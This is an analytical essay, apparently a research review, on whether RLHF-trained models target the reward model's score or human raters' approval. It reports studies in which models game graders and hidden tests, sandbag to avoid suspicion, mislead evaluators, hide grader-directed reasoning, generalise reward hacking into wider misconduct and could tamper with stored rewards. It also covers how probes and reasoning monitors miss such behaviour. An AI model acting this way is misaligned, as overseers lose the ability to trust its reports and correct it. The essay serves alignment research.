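The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing them would not lead a model to change how it builds a list. The training therefore seems to have produced or strengthened a broader responsiveness to graders. Whether thinking about graders transfers between tasks matters for the argument that training would favour a general concept of the grader. Here it did transfer, but only from one kind of coding problem to another.

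Kimi K2.5 changed less than gpt-oss-120b, which fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had responded to the training faster and reasoned more openly about reward. Højmark and colleagues count this as mild support for their measure. They also used the same documents about OpenAI for both models, and OpenAI's leadership may have little relevance for a model from another company. On the promise tasks, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error, mainly because Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors there, whichever documents it had read.

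### How reliable is the measurement?

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the o3 trend comes from one training run of one model family. Most of their tasks were also short and simple, unlike the long projects where they think misalignment would do the most damage.

A small gap is hard to interpret when a model doesn't reliably recall the documents. On the promise tasks, Kimi mentioned what it had learned about error handling in only about 1% of its answers. A model like this might be indifferent to the grader, or it might not think of the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if they applied it to a new model and found nothing, they wouldn't know whether the model was indifferent to graders or the recipe needed more work.

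Another concern is that training on documents changes the model, while the conclusions are about the model before that training. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the two versions broadly on unrelated tasks, but some of their checks show side effects. The models trained to please a known party sided with it in 67 to 72% of test cases before training on the documents and in only 37 to 46% afterwards, though they still clearly favoured it over the others. After the document training, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model did. It still cheated in another way, writing code that passed an impossible test in 39% of attempts, against 16% for the original. Weakening the trained behaviour in this way would probably make the gaps too small, but other side effects could make them too large.

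Chance differences between training runs look less worrying. Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the rates stayed within 6 points of one another. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the rates would probably vary more with independent sets.

The method also depends on models believing what they read. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected someone had planted the facts. After checking the flagged cases by hand, they found one passing suspicion, in a cheating model. The search could only find doubts that a model wrote down. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to be suspicious of their training documents. The researchers are unsure that the method will keep working on more capable models.

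### From a code grader to a reward model

For these models and tasks, neither learned habits alone nor a simple aim of serving the user can explain the results. The study supports the claim that some models put the grader ahead of the user, but it doesn't test whether they would put a reward model ahead of its raters. The invented grader is an automated code scorer that learned good style from professional software, not a network trained on people's comparisons of answers. The study also sets the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership, neither of whom supplied the judgments it learned from.

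A policy that valued the raters' approval might produce the same results. Suppose it learns from the documents that the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes, but learns nothing about what raters prefer. If it assumes that OpenAI designed the grader to reflect raters' judgment, the grader's preference is its best evidence of theirs, so it writes single quotes. Stating the users' preference separately keeps the policy from inferring it from the grader's, but the policy can still infer the raters' preference that way. Højmark and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting that a party or standard they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does.

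Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and suggest that a model trained with human feedback for conversation might be most sensitive in conversation to what is rewarded. Marks and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about reward models in particular. By Højmark and colleagues' account, Marks's team implanted beliefs in models about what reward models prefer and found that the models then behaved accordingly.

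## What do reasoning traces and internal activity reveal about the target?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning traces sometimes mention what the model is trying to satisfy. Researchers can also look for signs of a grader in a model's internal activity. Either kind of evidence could in principle show whether a model is trying to satisfy the reward model or human raters, but most published examples involve a script, hidden tests or an unspecified "grader".

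### An even answer to a request for an odd number

Højmark and colleagues published a trace from a late checkpoint of the o3 run in which they found the growing gap in the grader's favour. In the trace, a user asks for a random odd number. The prompt also contains metadata, apparently left there by accident, describing a grader that rewards even outputs. The model reasons that it should give an even number and returns 4.

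The user clearly asked for an odd number, so the model put something else ahead of the request when it answered 4. A model that valued the raters' approval would have had little reason to do this, since few people prefer an even number when the task is to give an odd one. But such a model might have taken the metadata as a description of what raters wanted. The metadata described only a rule, which a one-line program, a reward model or a person could apply, so we can't tell from the answer 4 which of these the model had in mind.

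In another trace, a model finds that a hidden file in its workspace, grader.py, checks for a certain way of parsing strings, and it adds this pattern to code that doesn't need it. The target here is plainly a script. In a third trace, the model ranks evaluators and graders above the user's instructions, but those evaluators and graders could include people as well as programs.

Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so they show that such reasoning happens but not how often. On evaluations designed to test for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. The share is higher if the model sometimes wrote about the grader but didn't take such an action. In up to a third of samples, the checkpoints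 searched for the grader, for example by opening a grading script. These rates come from situations chosen to bring out the behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

A model's actions also don't always show its target. In the study, one of the models that sided with users in a stated conflict did so because it expected graders to reward that choice. To someone who saw only its answer, it would have seemed to be serving the user.

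### Watchers, scoreboards and hidden tests

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines this kind of reasoning in more detail. It covers part of o3's training before any safety training. In tabletop games, "metagaming" means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The post uses the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task.

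Over this stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The excerpts they print concern several different overseers:

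- On a programming task that could not be done, the model wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, and whether they will catch its workaround.
- Under an instruction not to use code for intermediate calculations, it considers whether "they" can see the code it runs, and decides to obey.
- When it has to give a safety board a copy of answers it submitted privately, it asks whether a hidden evaluation will compare the two versions.
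- In a test of whether it will falsify a log, it guesses how the scoring works. A language model might judge how believable the answer is, a program might convert the answer into numbers and classify it, or the scoring might look for keywords.

The language model's guesses about the log come closest to describing a reward model, because two of them involve a network that evaluates the answer. But the language model was listing possibilities, and it didn't mention a network trained on people's choices. The programming example concerns tests, and the "they" who might see the code could be people or an automated monitor.

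The model's vocabulary doesn't show whether it values the reward model's judgment or human approval. In one trace, it writes that it wants to maximise its final reward and cares only about the grade for this conversation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. They also found that it used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for outside oversight, increasingly often as training went on. "Watchers" suggests people and "scoreboard" a machine, but we have no evidence that the model distinguishes between them. It used "Redwood", the name of a safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and for things only loosely connected to deception, evaluation or alignment.

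This would make sense if the model had one loose concept of whatever judges its work. A policy that values any grader's approval might have such a concept.

Models can also be wrong about what their grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe an alignment test that a model should pass by refusing dangerous instructions. The model may recognise the test but conclude that following the instructions earns the reward. If it then follows them, it is seeking reward but failing to get it. So we can't rule out reward-seeking just because the behaviour would score badly, and we need to know what the model believed.

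The reasoning also depends on the incentives. In one version of a question-answering test, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, according to the prompt. In the other, scoring below it would. The model talked more about being evaluated as training went on, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. This makes it less likely that training had simply made such talk a habit in every context.

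*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions the label and presents a sceptical rereading of the published transcripts.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of the company's internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. The two figures come from different models and aren't comparable. Traces therefore provide the least evidence in conversation, the setting that matters most for determining whether models value the reward model's judgment or human raters' approval.

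### A person who might check

In one case that Højmark and colleagues collect from other developers, the model does seem to have an observer in mind. According to their account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Here the model gave up some of its score to avoid an observer's suspicion. That counts against the idea that it simply wanted the highest score on this task. But a model might avoid suspicion without wanting approval, because it expects to lose its score if someone catches it. "Anyone" could also include an automated monitor.

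By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol targeted a program, apparently without regard to anyone's opinion of its work. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated it before release, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

### A user who claims to be a rater

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran an experiment with a prompt that names a human rater. Before the user's request, they added a paragraph in which the user introduces himself as John, one of the people who grade the model's answers for RLHF. He says he scores helpfulness and gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and he asks the model not to report the conversation.

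They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, for 150 steps. Each step used 32 requests, half of them harmful, with each included once with John's paragraph and once without it. The reward favoured full answers, except that it penalised answers to harmful requests when the paragraph was missing. They tested the model on 313 harmful requests that weren't used in training.

Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. By the end of training, it gave them to 96% of requests with the paragraph and under 1% without it. Another language model read the reasoning that preceded the harmful answers and found that in 94% of cases the trained model treated the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to answer. In 22% of cases, the trained model noted that the conversation might be a test and answered anyway.

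A paraphrase that avoided the original wording also drew harmful answers, and paragraphs that denied the user was a grader had less effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to particular words. Khursheed and colleagues therefore show that training can produce a model whose reasoning appeals to a human rater's wishes and whose answers depend partly on what the supposed rater says.

This is much weaker evidence that the model values human approval. John never scored anything. The reward came from a language model that judged how fully each answer delivered what was requested, so training favoured full answers after this paragraph whatever the model being trained thought of John. The paragraph also ties John's opinion to the scores it says he gives, so a model that wanted his good opinion would answer, and so would one that wanted a high score from whoever was grading. Separating these two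 motives would require John to say that he likes full answers but that the reward model scores them low.

Mentioning the grader may not have been necessary for the model to learn this behaviour. In their main experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used a trigger that doesn't mention a grader: they rewrote harmful requests as mathematical problems. The share of rewritten requests that gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully still rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. A model can therefore learn this kind of conditional behaviour without caring who scores it. The experiment with John was also a single training run on one small model.

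Before the additional training, gpt-oss-20b, which its developer had already trained, did not give harmful answers to please a supposed rater. It may not have believed him, or its rules against harm may have taken priority over pleasing him.

### Graders that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic has checked its models' internal activity for awareness of graders. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a monitor to recognise patterns in them. Højmark and colleagues, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, report that such a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled. This happened even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news summary, Anthropic says that the model's awareness of testing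 did not affect its behaviour.

How much the 5% means depends on how often the monitor is wrong. If it falsely flagged 3% of episodes, for example, more than half of its detections would be mistakes. It could also miss forms of awareness it wasn't trained to recognise.

The findings for Claude Fable 5 go further because they include an intervention. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to compare training environments. Some environments were easier to hack, meaning that a model could more easily earn the reward without doing the task properly. The probes showed that the model represented these environments differently from the others. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders.

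Anthropic then weakened the model's representation of the grader by steering, which means altering the model's activations while it runs. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a probe alone, since a model can represent something without using it. Here the representation, or something else the steering disturbed, was helping the model earn reward.

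But a model could use information about its grader without valuing the grader's judgment. Suppose a programmer only wants to build what the client needs, and reads the acceptance tests to find out what that is. If she forgot the tests, she would probably pass fewer of them, even though she was never aiming to pass them. A model that wants to complete its task could likewise use its beliefs about the grader to work out what counts as complete. In their shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues accordingly describe both of Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

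Neither result shows whether the target is the reward model's judgment or the raters' approval. To tell them apart, researchers would first have to find separate representations of the reward model and the raters, and it isn't clear that a language model has them. If it does, weakening each in turn when the reward model and the raters disagree would be a more direct test than steering against graders in general.

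### When the stated reason isn't the cause

A model's reasoning may justify an action that training has already made likely. Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with mathematical problems gives good evidence of this. They applied the same reinforcement learning to the original gpt-oss-20b and to versions of it that they had first trained to follow a written constitution. In most versions, the constitution included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm.

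After 120 steps, the original model and the models with a constitution gave harmful answers at similar rates (92% and 85–91%), but their reasoning was very different. The models with a constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The same reward produced similar behaviour with and without this argument, so the argument probably wasn't the main cause.

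The same could be true of John. A model that training has pushed to answer might cite his paragraph because it supplies a convenient reason for answering. The 94% figure measures how often the reasoning used that reason, so it doesn't show how often the model would have refused without it.

Still, what a model writes in its reasoning can affect what it does. Khursheed and colleagues started the constitution-trained models' reasoning with either a sentence about checking the request against the constitution or one that restated the problem. In 677 of 3,458 cases, about 20%, the model answered with one opening and refused with the other. In 524 of those, it refused only with the constitution opening.

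### Silence and indifference

A model may be thinking about a grader even when its reasoning trace doesn't mention one. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of transcripts at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming fell only slightly on the impossible programming task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and rose on the question-answering test, from 23.5% to 54.5%.

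If thoughts about graders lower a model's score, training could teach the model to keep them out of its traces without removing the motive behind them. Some graders for recent OpenAI models did read the models' reasoning, and their scores fed into the reward, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agrees with the analysis of the consequences in OpenAI's report. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related objection to Anthropic's evaluations, which is that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever never appears in the text.

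Reasoning traces that often mention graders can also mislead, because a model may think about its overseers and then ignore their wishes or act against them. In the safety board test, o3 considered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The extra reasoning may not have changed the model's choices, or it may have made some more honest and others less so.

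## How would the two kinds of model behave differently?

Researchers have not established from a model's reasoning or internal activity whether it aims for a high score from the reward model or for the raters' approval. Its behaviour could reveal this in situations where the two aims call for different actions. Two idealised policies help identify what to look for. The score-valuer aims for a high score from whichever reward model currently scores its answers, while the rater-valuer aims for answers that the raters will think well of. Both understand how developers train them. A third policy, included for comparison, has only learned habits.

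| Situation | Score-valuer | Rater-valuer | Learned habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody scores the answers | May stop doing what scores well | Carries on | Carry on |
| Raters learn more or get more time | Waits for the reward model to change | Adapts to their better judgment | Carry on |
| Developers fix a quirk in the reward model | Drops the behaviour on hearing the news | Never had a reason for it, if it knew the raters' taste | Fade only with further training |
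| The policy could report a quirk | Reports if reporting pays | Reports, unless this makes it look bad | Depends on past training |
| The policy can change its stored score | Changes it, if it values the stored number | Leaves it alone | Leave it alone |

These are the simplest predictions. Each depends on assumptions about exactly what the policy values and knows, and some reverse when those assumptions change.

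### When nobody is scoring

Suppose the reward model gives vague answers 2 extra points. The score-valuer also slightly prefers to be clear, and that preference is worth half a point to it. During training, it is sure that the reward model will score its answer, so it writes vaguely. After release, it thinks there is a 10% chance of a score. Vagueness is then worth 0.2 points on average, which is less than half a point, so it writes clearly. It would do the same at any chance below 25%.

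This assumes that the policy values the scores it actually receives. Carlsmith notes that a policy might instead value the reward it would get if developers selected its episode for evaluation. Such a policy disregards the other 90% of cases and keeps writing vaguely. A policy that values actual reward might try to get its episode included in training, because it receives no reward for an unscored answer.

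Training may favour policies that always act as though they are in training. Redwood Research points out that a policy which slacks off whenever it believes it is in real use loses reward each time it mistakes training for real use. This pressure is weak, though, if during training the policy is never as confident that it is in real use as it will be after release. Developers may also keep training and scoring a model after release.

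A model that values the raters' approval keeps the same goal when scoring ends, because what the raters would think of a response doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the reward model. This assumes the model values their hypothetical opinion. If it instead wants real people to approve of what they read, it has more to gain after release than during training, and it should shift its attention from the raters to the users.

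Continued good behaviour after scoring stops is therefore weak evidence, because we would expect it from a rater-valuer, a model acting on learned habits, and one version of the score-valuer. A sudden change in behaviour when the model comes to believe that no reward model is involved would be more informative.

### When the raters know more

Suppose raters with three minutes per question approve of a confident but wrong answer about a drug dose, which they would reject if they had an hour and a reference book. The reward model learned from the hurried judgments. If the raters now get the hour and the book but the developers haven't yet retrained the reward model, a model that values the reward model's score keeps giving the wrong dose, and so does one that learned the answer as a habit.

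The rater-valuer should correct the dose as soon as it learns about the extra time, if it knows the right dose and cares about the raters' current opinion. It might instead care about what the original raters would have thought in three minutes. Training can't easily select between these versions if the raters had the same amount of time throughout.

Developers could try to teach a model how its behaviour should change under stronger evaluation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method for this that labels training examples by how they were evaluated. Its two experiments were deliberately small and offer only initial evidence that such labels can steer a model. A model that learned well how to adjust to stronger evaluation would behave more like a rater-valuer that follows improving judgment, whatever it valued.

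### When developers fix the reward model

If developers announced that they had retrained the reward model to stop overrating vagueness, a model that values the reward model's score would start writing clearly at once. A model that values the human raters' approval would already have been writing clearly if it knew they disliked vagueness.

But a model that values raters' approval could also switch at once through belief transfer, if it had believed raters liked vague answers and took the announcement as evidence of what they actually like. The change can distinguish the two policies only if it moves the score away from the raters' opinion, as in the proposed experiment with long mathematics solutions.

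If the developers retrain the reward model without telling the policy, the policy can't respond immediately, whatever it values. Further training gradually changes what it writes, but how widely the change generalises may depend on its values. If the new reward model penalises vague medical answers, a policy that comes to value clarity would also write more clearly about law, while one that values the score may learn only that vagueness loses points in medicine.

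Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about alignment training in general. If training corrects a model's beliefs about what graders reward, but not its preferences, the improvement may not extend far beyond its training situations. They report preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. However, a model can be aware of its graders without valuing their judgment. The result also doesn't show whether a model values the score or the raters' approval, since a model that values approval could learn an equally narrow lesson about what raters dislike in medical answers.

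### When the policy could report a quirk

Suppose the policy notices that the reward model overrates vagueness, and expects developers to fix this if they hear about it. If the quirk adds 2 points on 4 of every 100 prompts, keeping quiet would gain the policy 800 points over the next 10,000 answers. A score-valuer that cares about all its future scores therefore has a reason to say nothing. One that cares only about the current episode doesn't value those later points, and would report the quirk for a small reward now.

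Developers could use this by rewarding reports separately. Redwood Research explains that if a model receives a separate reward for checking past work or confessing to reward hacking, the confession counts as a different episode from the hacking itself. A score-valuer that cares only about the current episode then has good reason to confess. Rewarding reports would also encourage it to invent quirks, so developers would need to verify the reports, perhaps by asking people to compare the answers. Carlsmith similarly expects models that seek reward on the episode to show their full ability on tasks whose results people can check, because holding back would only reduce their reward.

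The rater-valuer should report the vagueness quirk without payment, since the raters would presumably appreciate it. It has less reason to report the raters' own weaknesses. If they tend to approve of overconfident answers, the policy would lose some approval by telling them so. It may also avoid reporting a quirk that it has been exploiting, because the report would expose its earlier answers. So a policy that readily reports the reward model's errors but is reluctant to discuss the raters' errors looks more like a rater-valuer.

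A single report doesn't reveal much, because a policy that learned to point out problems in documents might point out this one too, without taking its score or anyone's opinion into account.

### When the policy can change its score

Carlsmith's warning about the different links in the reward process matters most here, because the link a policy values affects what it has reason to tamper with. A policy that values the stored reward number has a reason to change it. If the policy instead values the reward model's judgment of its answer, changing the number achieves nothing, because the judgment would stay the same. The policy would have more reason to interfere with the reward model or its inputs.

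A policy that values the raters' approval gains nothing by changing the reward machinery, because the change wouldn't improve the raters' opinion of it, and they would probably think less of it if they found out. A policy with only learned habits would have no urge to change the machinery either, just as Turner's trash-collecting robot had no urge to press its own reward button.

Carlsmith and Redwood Research discuss "honest tests" based on this situation. Developers truthfully tell a model that it controls its own reward inside an isolated system, then see what it does. A score-valuer should take the reward even if it expects developers to object later. A rater-valuer should refuse, because people are watching. Taking the reward therefore suggests that the model is a score-valuer, but refusing doesn't show that it is a rater-valuer, since a model with longer-term plans would also refuse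 in order to look trustworthy.

The model also has to believe the offer. It may reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does. Carlsmith adds that if a model wants its behaviour reinforced, and developers will train against its behaviour in the test, the test doesn't offer what the model wants. Redwood Research warns that training against the results could just teach a model to distrust such offers.

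### Fooling a network and fooling people

The two targets also give a policy reasons for different kinds of manipulation. A score-valuer would have a reason to use near-nonsense strings if it knew its reward model scored them highly, but a person would see at once that something was wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, mention a similar case from before reward models were used. Researchers rewarded a summarising model for its score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the model wrote barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues argue that such exploits do less harm because people recognise the bad output and can reject it.

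A model that values human raters' approval gains nothing from a nonsense sentence, because it has to appeal to people. Giving a good answer is often the best way to do that. But when it can't give one, or when the raters are wrong about what a good answer is, it has reason to persuade, flatter or mislead them.

The strength of this reason depends on how well people check. Suppose the policy has no reliable answer to a question. If it admits this, 40% of raters approve. If it bluffs, 65% approve when nobody checks and none approve when somebody does. Bluffing wins more approval on average as long as the chance of a check is below about 38%. Checking more often than that removes the reason to bluff, but below that rate the policy also gains by making its answers harder to check.

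A model that values the reward model's score and one that values human approval would use some of the same forms of manipulation, because a reward model learns from people and picks up some of their weaknesses. If raters like flattery and the reward model has learned this, both models will flatter. Tricks that work on only one target would be clearer evidence. If a model produces strange text that raises the score but puts people off, that suggests it values the score. Appealing to something it knows about a particular rater, when the reward model doesn't reward this, suggests that it values the rater's approval.

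### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. The models are small and old by now, but the researchers measured the effect on real people.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage and a question, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote programs. Its reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

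They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
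|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The trained models cited invented statistics more convincingly, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the students' errors.

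The passage results are in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code never gave the reward models the passage. It also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little besides sounding convincing. In their own reproduction, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

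Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it stayed at about 50%. They tested only this version and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack information, but their paper doesn't say so. The programming result has a milder version of this issue, because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong those incentives are in standard training.

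Even without these problems, we couldn't tell from the study whether the models valued the reward model's score or human approval. A score-valuer would learn to write convincing arguments because the reward model can't check them, and those arguments would also convince people who lack time to check. A rater-valuer would write the same arguments in order to convince people. A model that valued neither would also write them if it had learned to sound authoritative because training reinforced it.

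A program that passes two simple tests is fairly likely to pass other simple tests, whatever its author was aiming at, so the model need not have been anticipating people when it wrote programs that passed evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct rather than to earn the flawed rewards, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The misleading behaviour therefore depended on what training rewarded, as all three explanations predict.

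They also tried a probe on the trained model's internal activity. A similar probe had reliably caught another model that researchers had trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance. The result fits learned habits slightly better than deliberate deception, although a probe that works on one kind of model may not work on another.

### From gaming a score to wider misconduct

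If a policy learns to exploit one grader because it values scores, it should also look for weaknesses in other graders. It has no obvious reason to misbehave where no score is at stake, so misconduct in those settings needs another explanation.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how far such behaviour can spread. According to Wen and colleagues, the researchers trained a model on deliberately flawed rewards that led it towards known misleading behaviours, such as flattery, and gave it hidden reasoning to help it exploit those rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite the study when they warn that a reward-seeker might try to take control of the reward process itself. Because the researchers designed the rewards to be exploited, the study can't show how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour.

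MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models that had learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In an earlier example, models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

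MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave their models RLHF safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared from tests that looked like chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The training corrected behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered, much as in the example of vague medical answers. That could be because the models learned where graders would object, or because they formed separate habits for chat and agentic work.

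Inoculation prompting gives a better idea of what was spreading. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on this task, and they leave it out when they use the model. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the technique in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

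The added instruction greatly reduces the wider misconduct even though it doesn't stop a model from exploiting the reward during training, which suggests that exploiting rewards isn't enough to cause that misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with being misaligned, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. If they're right, much of the misconduct spreads because of what cheating implies about the model's character, rather than because the model values the score or the raters' approval.

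Inoculation might also make score-valuing less likely. If developers tell the policy to write vaguely whenever the reward model overrates vagueness, a policy that values following instructions earns the extra points too, so a policy that values the score no longer has an advantage. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence that the resulting behaviour can stay tied to the prompt. Two small models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by exploiting a loophole in the tests. With an extra sentence in the prompt during training, they cheated almost every time, but cheating nearly vanished when the researchers removed the sentence. A model that had come to value passing the tests should have kept cheating, unless it thought the tests no longer counted.

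### The limits of inoculation

Removing an inoculation instruction after training doesn't reliably remove what the model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. When trained without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the format of those examples. When trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role play, it rarely did so after the instruction was removed, but restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%. Similarly worded instructions sometimes triggered the behavior too, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

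These models learned from fixed examples, while in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on false trivia answers. Under the original inoculation instruction, a model trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. These differences may partly explain why Anthropic's results were better, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes cite a separate finding that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

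Africa and Holmes tried to fix the problem by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type, then removing the token before releasing the model. In one test, on a model trained to give reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier version of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after theirs. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could still find prompts that brought part of it back in two of the three models.

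Inoculation also worked less well on behaviour close to approval-seeking. Africa and Holmes scored how much models gamed a stated measure of success, on a scale of 0 to 100. For a model built on Qwen, the earlier version of inoculation lowered the score from 78 to 17. A different test measured how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer. The earlier version lowered that rate from 30% to 18% for the Qwen model and made almost no difference for one built on OLMo, another open model. The new token did worse than the earlier version on both tests. The measures differ and the second test covered only two models, but the results suggest that a method that reduces gaming of a metric may not work equally well on pleasing people.

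### Which target is safer?

A score-valuer is safer in some ways while developers supervise it closely. It has less direct reason to influence people, and many of its exploits would look odd to them. Carlsmith points out that once developers have established that a model seeks reward on the episode, they know what it wants and which incentives it will respond to. If the episode is short, the model also has little reason to support plans that would benefit it only later. But this depends on what counts as an episode, since a model that wants its stored score to remain unchanged forever would have a reason to keep control of it indefinitely.

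The main problem with a score-seeking model is that its good conduct depends on the score, much as the late o3 checkpoint's promise-keeping depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. If scoring stops and the model cares only about actual scores, its main goal gives it no reason to be honest or helpful, so its weaker motives matter more. Redwood Research expects that a model with some good values might do better work once it thinks training is over, whereas one with a slight desire for long-term power could become more dangerous.

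A model that values human raters' approval still has human judgment as its standard when scoring stops, and it can improve as people learn more. But its failures are harder to notice, because developers are also human and may approve of the same misleading answers the raters did. A test that the model knows about would probably not reveal them either, because its goal is to behave well in front of observers.

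How a model that values human approval behaves depends on whose approval it values, and when they give it. If it values what people would think after learning everything relevant, including how it produced the answer, it gains nothing by bluffing. That kind of approval would be a considerably safer target than the reward model's score, especially for work that nobody will score. If the model values the impression an answer makes in the first three minutes, it has a lasting reason to deceive people, and a closely supervised model that values the score seems easier to manage. Ordinary RLHF collects judgments closer to these quick impressions.

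Developers' corrections could also favour the more dangerous kind of rater-valuer. If developers penalise every exploit that looks wrong to them, the strange inputs that a score-valuer would use will tend to disappear, while convincing mistakes remain. Redwood Research recommends keeping some high-quality oversight out of training and using it only to check the finished model. The checkers would need more time or expertise than the original raters to catch a model that manages impressions, or the same answers could mislead them too.
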